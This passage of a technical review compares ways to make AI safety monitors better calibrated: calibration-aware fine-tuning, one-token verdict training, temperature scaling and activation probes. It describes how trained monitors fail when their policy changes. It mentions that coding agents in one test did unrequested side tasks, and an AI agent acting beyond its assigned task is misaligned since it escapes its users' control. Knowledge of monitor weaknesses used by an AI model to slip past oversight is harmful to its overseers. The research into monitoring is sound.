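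They propose one training method for each regime. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains on exam questions with ordinary cross-entropy, applied only to the answer letter:

loss = −log P(correct letter given the question)

The second method, regularized CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the question, which raises accuracy but makes the model overconfident again. To counter this, it adds a calibration penalty:

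loss = −log P(question and correct letter) + w × (squared gap between the model's probabilities and a target)

The method sets the target by sorting the questions into bins by the model's highest probability and calculating the accuracy in each bin. If the model is right on 70% of the questions where its highest probability is between 0.9 and 1, the target for its favorite option on those questions is 0.7, and the other options share the remaining 0.3. The method recalculates the targets during training. It suits a yes/no monitor, because with two options the other one gets the whole 0.3. The penalty can't replace the first term. When the researchers trained the Tülu model below on the penalty alone, its ECE fell to 0.0002, but its accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance.

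They trained four models on 3,000 questions from three exam datasets, then tested them on other questions from those datasets and on a new science exam. The first three columns of numbers give the ECE of the model's top answer on the familiar exams, with the ECE on the new exam in parentheses:

| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | CFT | Accuracy before → after CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu) | 0.195 (0.121) | 0.113 (0.068) | 0.024 (0.069) | 62% → 64% |
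| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 (0.085) | 0.060 (0.022) | 0.038 (0.033) | 43% → 45% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 (0.133) | 0.067 (0.116) | 0.054 (0.023) | 62% → 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 (0.132) | 0.080 (0.099) | 0.065 (0.042) | 63% → 65% |

CFT improved both calibration and accuracy for all four models. Regularized CFT raised accuracy on the familiar exams much further. The Tülu model, for example, went from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. It gained only two points on the new exam, so most of what it learned seems specific to the three datasets.

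The advantage over temperature scaling is less clear than Xiao and colleagues suggest. On the new exam, temperature scaling did better for Vicuna and about equally well for the Tülu model. When they calculated ECE over all four options instead of just the top one, temperature scaling had the lower ECE for all four models on the familiar exams. This measure is more relevant to monitors, because a harm score has to be accurate whether or not "harmful" is the answer the model rates most likely. Their temperatures may also have been poorly fitted. Jin, Wang and colleagues tested the same four models, and a temperature fitted on the right exams brought the Tülu model's ECE down to 0.022.

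The paper presents Vicuna as an example of RLHF but describes only fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared. The results for the other three models show that CFT can repair miscalibration in models trained with DPO, but they provide little evidence about RLHF.

### Training on one-token verdicts

Martin and Roger train on monitoring tasks directly. They gave Qwen3 models a policy and a transcript and trained them to answer "1" or "0", with a loss that counts only this token:

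loss = −log P(correct verdict)

This training uses cross-entropy again, which, unlike a preference reward, favors true probabilities. The loss applies to the token that the monitor's score comes from, so in principle the training undoes the cause of the distortion.

The model can learn middling probabilities only from uncertain cases, and some of Martin and Roger's data had few of them. For example, their prompts for generating AI-written conversations about cyberattacks asked for clear-cut cases. A model trained on such data could minimize its loss with scores near 0 and 1. Roughly half of the planned scenarios were harmful, so the scores would also need a correction for the rate of harm in ordinary traffic. The paper's plots show that training separated the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts better and centered them better around zero log-odds. The paper doesn't report ECE, so better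 calibration here is mostly a prediction of the theory.

The evidence on ranking is stronger. The main test used transcripts of coding agents, some of which did an unrequested task alongside the one the user had set. The score was the probability of the token "1" when the model answered without reasoning, and a number from 0 to 100 stated by the model when it used reasoning.

Training on the cyberattack conversations alone gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on other agent transcripts. Adding cyberattack data to a small set of agent transcripts also helped, even when there was 14 times as much cyberattack data as transcript data. An operator with few labelled agent transcripts could therefore add data about a related harm that is easier to find. The benefit depends on how closely the tasks are related, since chemical-weapons conversations and film reviews transferred less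 well to agent monitoring.

The training also improved scores given after reasoning, although it included no reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, training on one-token cyberattack verdicts raised the AUROC with reasoning from 0.84 to 0.94. After one-token training on agent transcripts, a model that reasoned before scoring did about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning to do so. One-token training followed by reinforcement learning worked best. The reinforcement learning gave full reward to any number on the correct side of 50. For a harmful transcript, 51 and 99 received the same reward, so there was no incentive for calibrated numbers. Martin and Roger didn't tune the reinforcement learning heavily, and a better setup might have done more.

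The model can also be trained without true labels. It labelled transcripts after reasoning, learned to give the same verdicts in one token, and repeated the cycle. After five rounds, it ranked transcripts almost as well as a model trained on the true labels. But the model learns to match its own verdicts, so it could become more confident in errors it makes consistently.

The benefits held when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0". Individual scores also became more consistent between formats. One-token training might also help models that normally have to reason before answering. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, had to answer immediately. Its ranking was at about chance or worse before training and improved afterward.

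### When the trained monitor ignores a new prompt

Martin and Roger found two ways in which a trained monitor stops following its prompt. In the first, which they call "overflowing", a model trained to flag only cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, although its prompt was still only about cyberattacks. The second is "sticking", in which the model keeps doing its old task after the prompt changes. When asked whether the user was French, a model trained on cyberattacks still answered "yes" to conversations about cyberattacks, although it had answered the question correctly before training.

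Neither failure would show up in a test on the original task. If an operator trains a monitor and later revises the policy, the monitor's scores could still reflect the old policy. Before relying on the monitor to apply the new policy, the operator should test it on transcripts where the two policies disagree.

Ordinary instruction training afterwards largely fixed both problems, with only a slight loss on the original task. Shuffling the verdicts and instruction examples together gave the verdicts too little influence, because each verdict contributes one token to the loss, while the instruction examples averaged about 4,000 tokens. Training on 3,000 verdicts first and then on 200,000 instruction examples preserved most of the benefit. Giving the verdicts more weight in the loss also worked.

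The replies in those instruction examples came from the same Qwen3 models, so the second stage changed the models' behavior very little. Preference tuning could change the verdict probabilities much more. It would be safer to do the one-token training last, or to measure calibration again after any later stage.

### Classifiers that read internal activations

A monitor can also skip the output layer. An activation classifier, or probe, takes the model's internal state h at some position and fits a logistic regression to it:

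score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The operator fits w and b on labelled cases with log loss, which again rewards true probabilities, and the language model itself doesn't change.

Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI compared probes on a tuned GPT-4o model with the same model's usual zero-shot score, the gap between its "yes" and "no" logits. The zero-shot score was a strong baseline for detecting harassment and violence, but probes beat it when they had enough labels. Their advantage was largest in detecting the model's own wrong answers to obscure questions. With few labels, the best method was to show the model the monitoring question and probe its state at the last token before its answer. Adding the yes/no logit gap to this probe improved it little, so the state seems to have already contained the useful information in that gap.

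This suggests that a tuned model can have better information about a case than its "yes" probability conveys. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the zero-shot monitor, because the researchers put little effort into its prompt and didn't let it reason. They mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on more data, did as well as the best probes or slightly better.

Probes can need far less computation than prompted monitors when they read states that the monitored model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), probes matched prompted and fine-tuned medium-sized monitors with about a millionth of the computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes beat larger prompted models at spotting harmful requests, though again the prompts had received little work. *Monitoring Activations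 for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points to recent systems that use probes as a first filter and send suspicious cases to a monitor that needs more computation.

### What each option requires

| Option | Model access | Labelled cases | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Token probabilities | A few hundred | Almost none |
| Base model as monitor | Base model's token probabilities | A few worked examples | One pass over a longer prompt |
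| Base model scores the tuned model's verdict | Token probabilities from both models | None | A second model's pass |
| Mixing weights | Weights of both models | None at λ = 0.5, some to choose a better λ | A short merge, then no extra cost |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Tuned model's weights | 3,000 in the study | A short training run |
| One-token training | Tuned model's weights | About 3,000 to 50,000 in the study, or the model's own labels | A training run |
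| Probe after a monitoring question | Internal states | Up to about 2,000 in the moderation tests | Same as a zero-shot monitor |
| Probe on the monitored model | Internal states of that model | Usually more than with a monitoring question | Almost none |

Operators who rent a model can usually only fit a temperature, and only if the provider returns token probabilities. Those with open weights but no labels can try mixed weights or a base model's scores, but they have to label some transcripts to find out whether either improves the monitor. A few hundred labels are enough to fit a temperature, so the other options are worth using only if they improve the ranking. Martin and Roger's training and Tillman and Mossing's probes did improve it on monitoring tasks. Nobody has yet shown that mixed weights or calibration-aware fine-tuning do.
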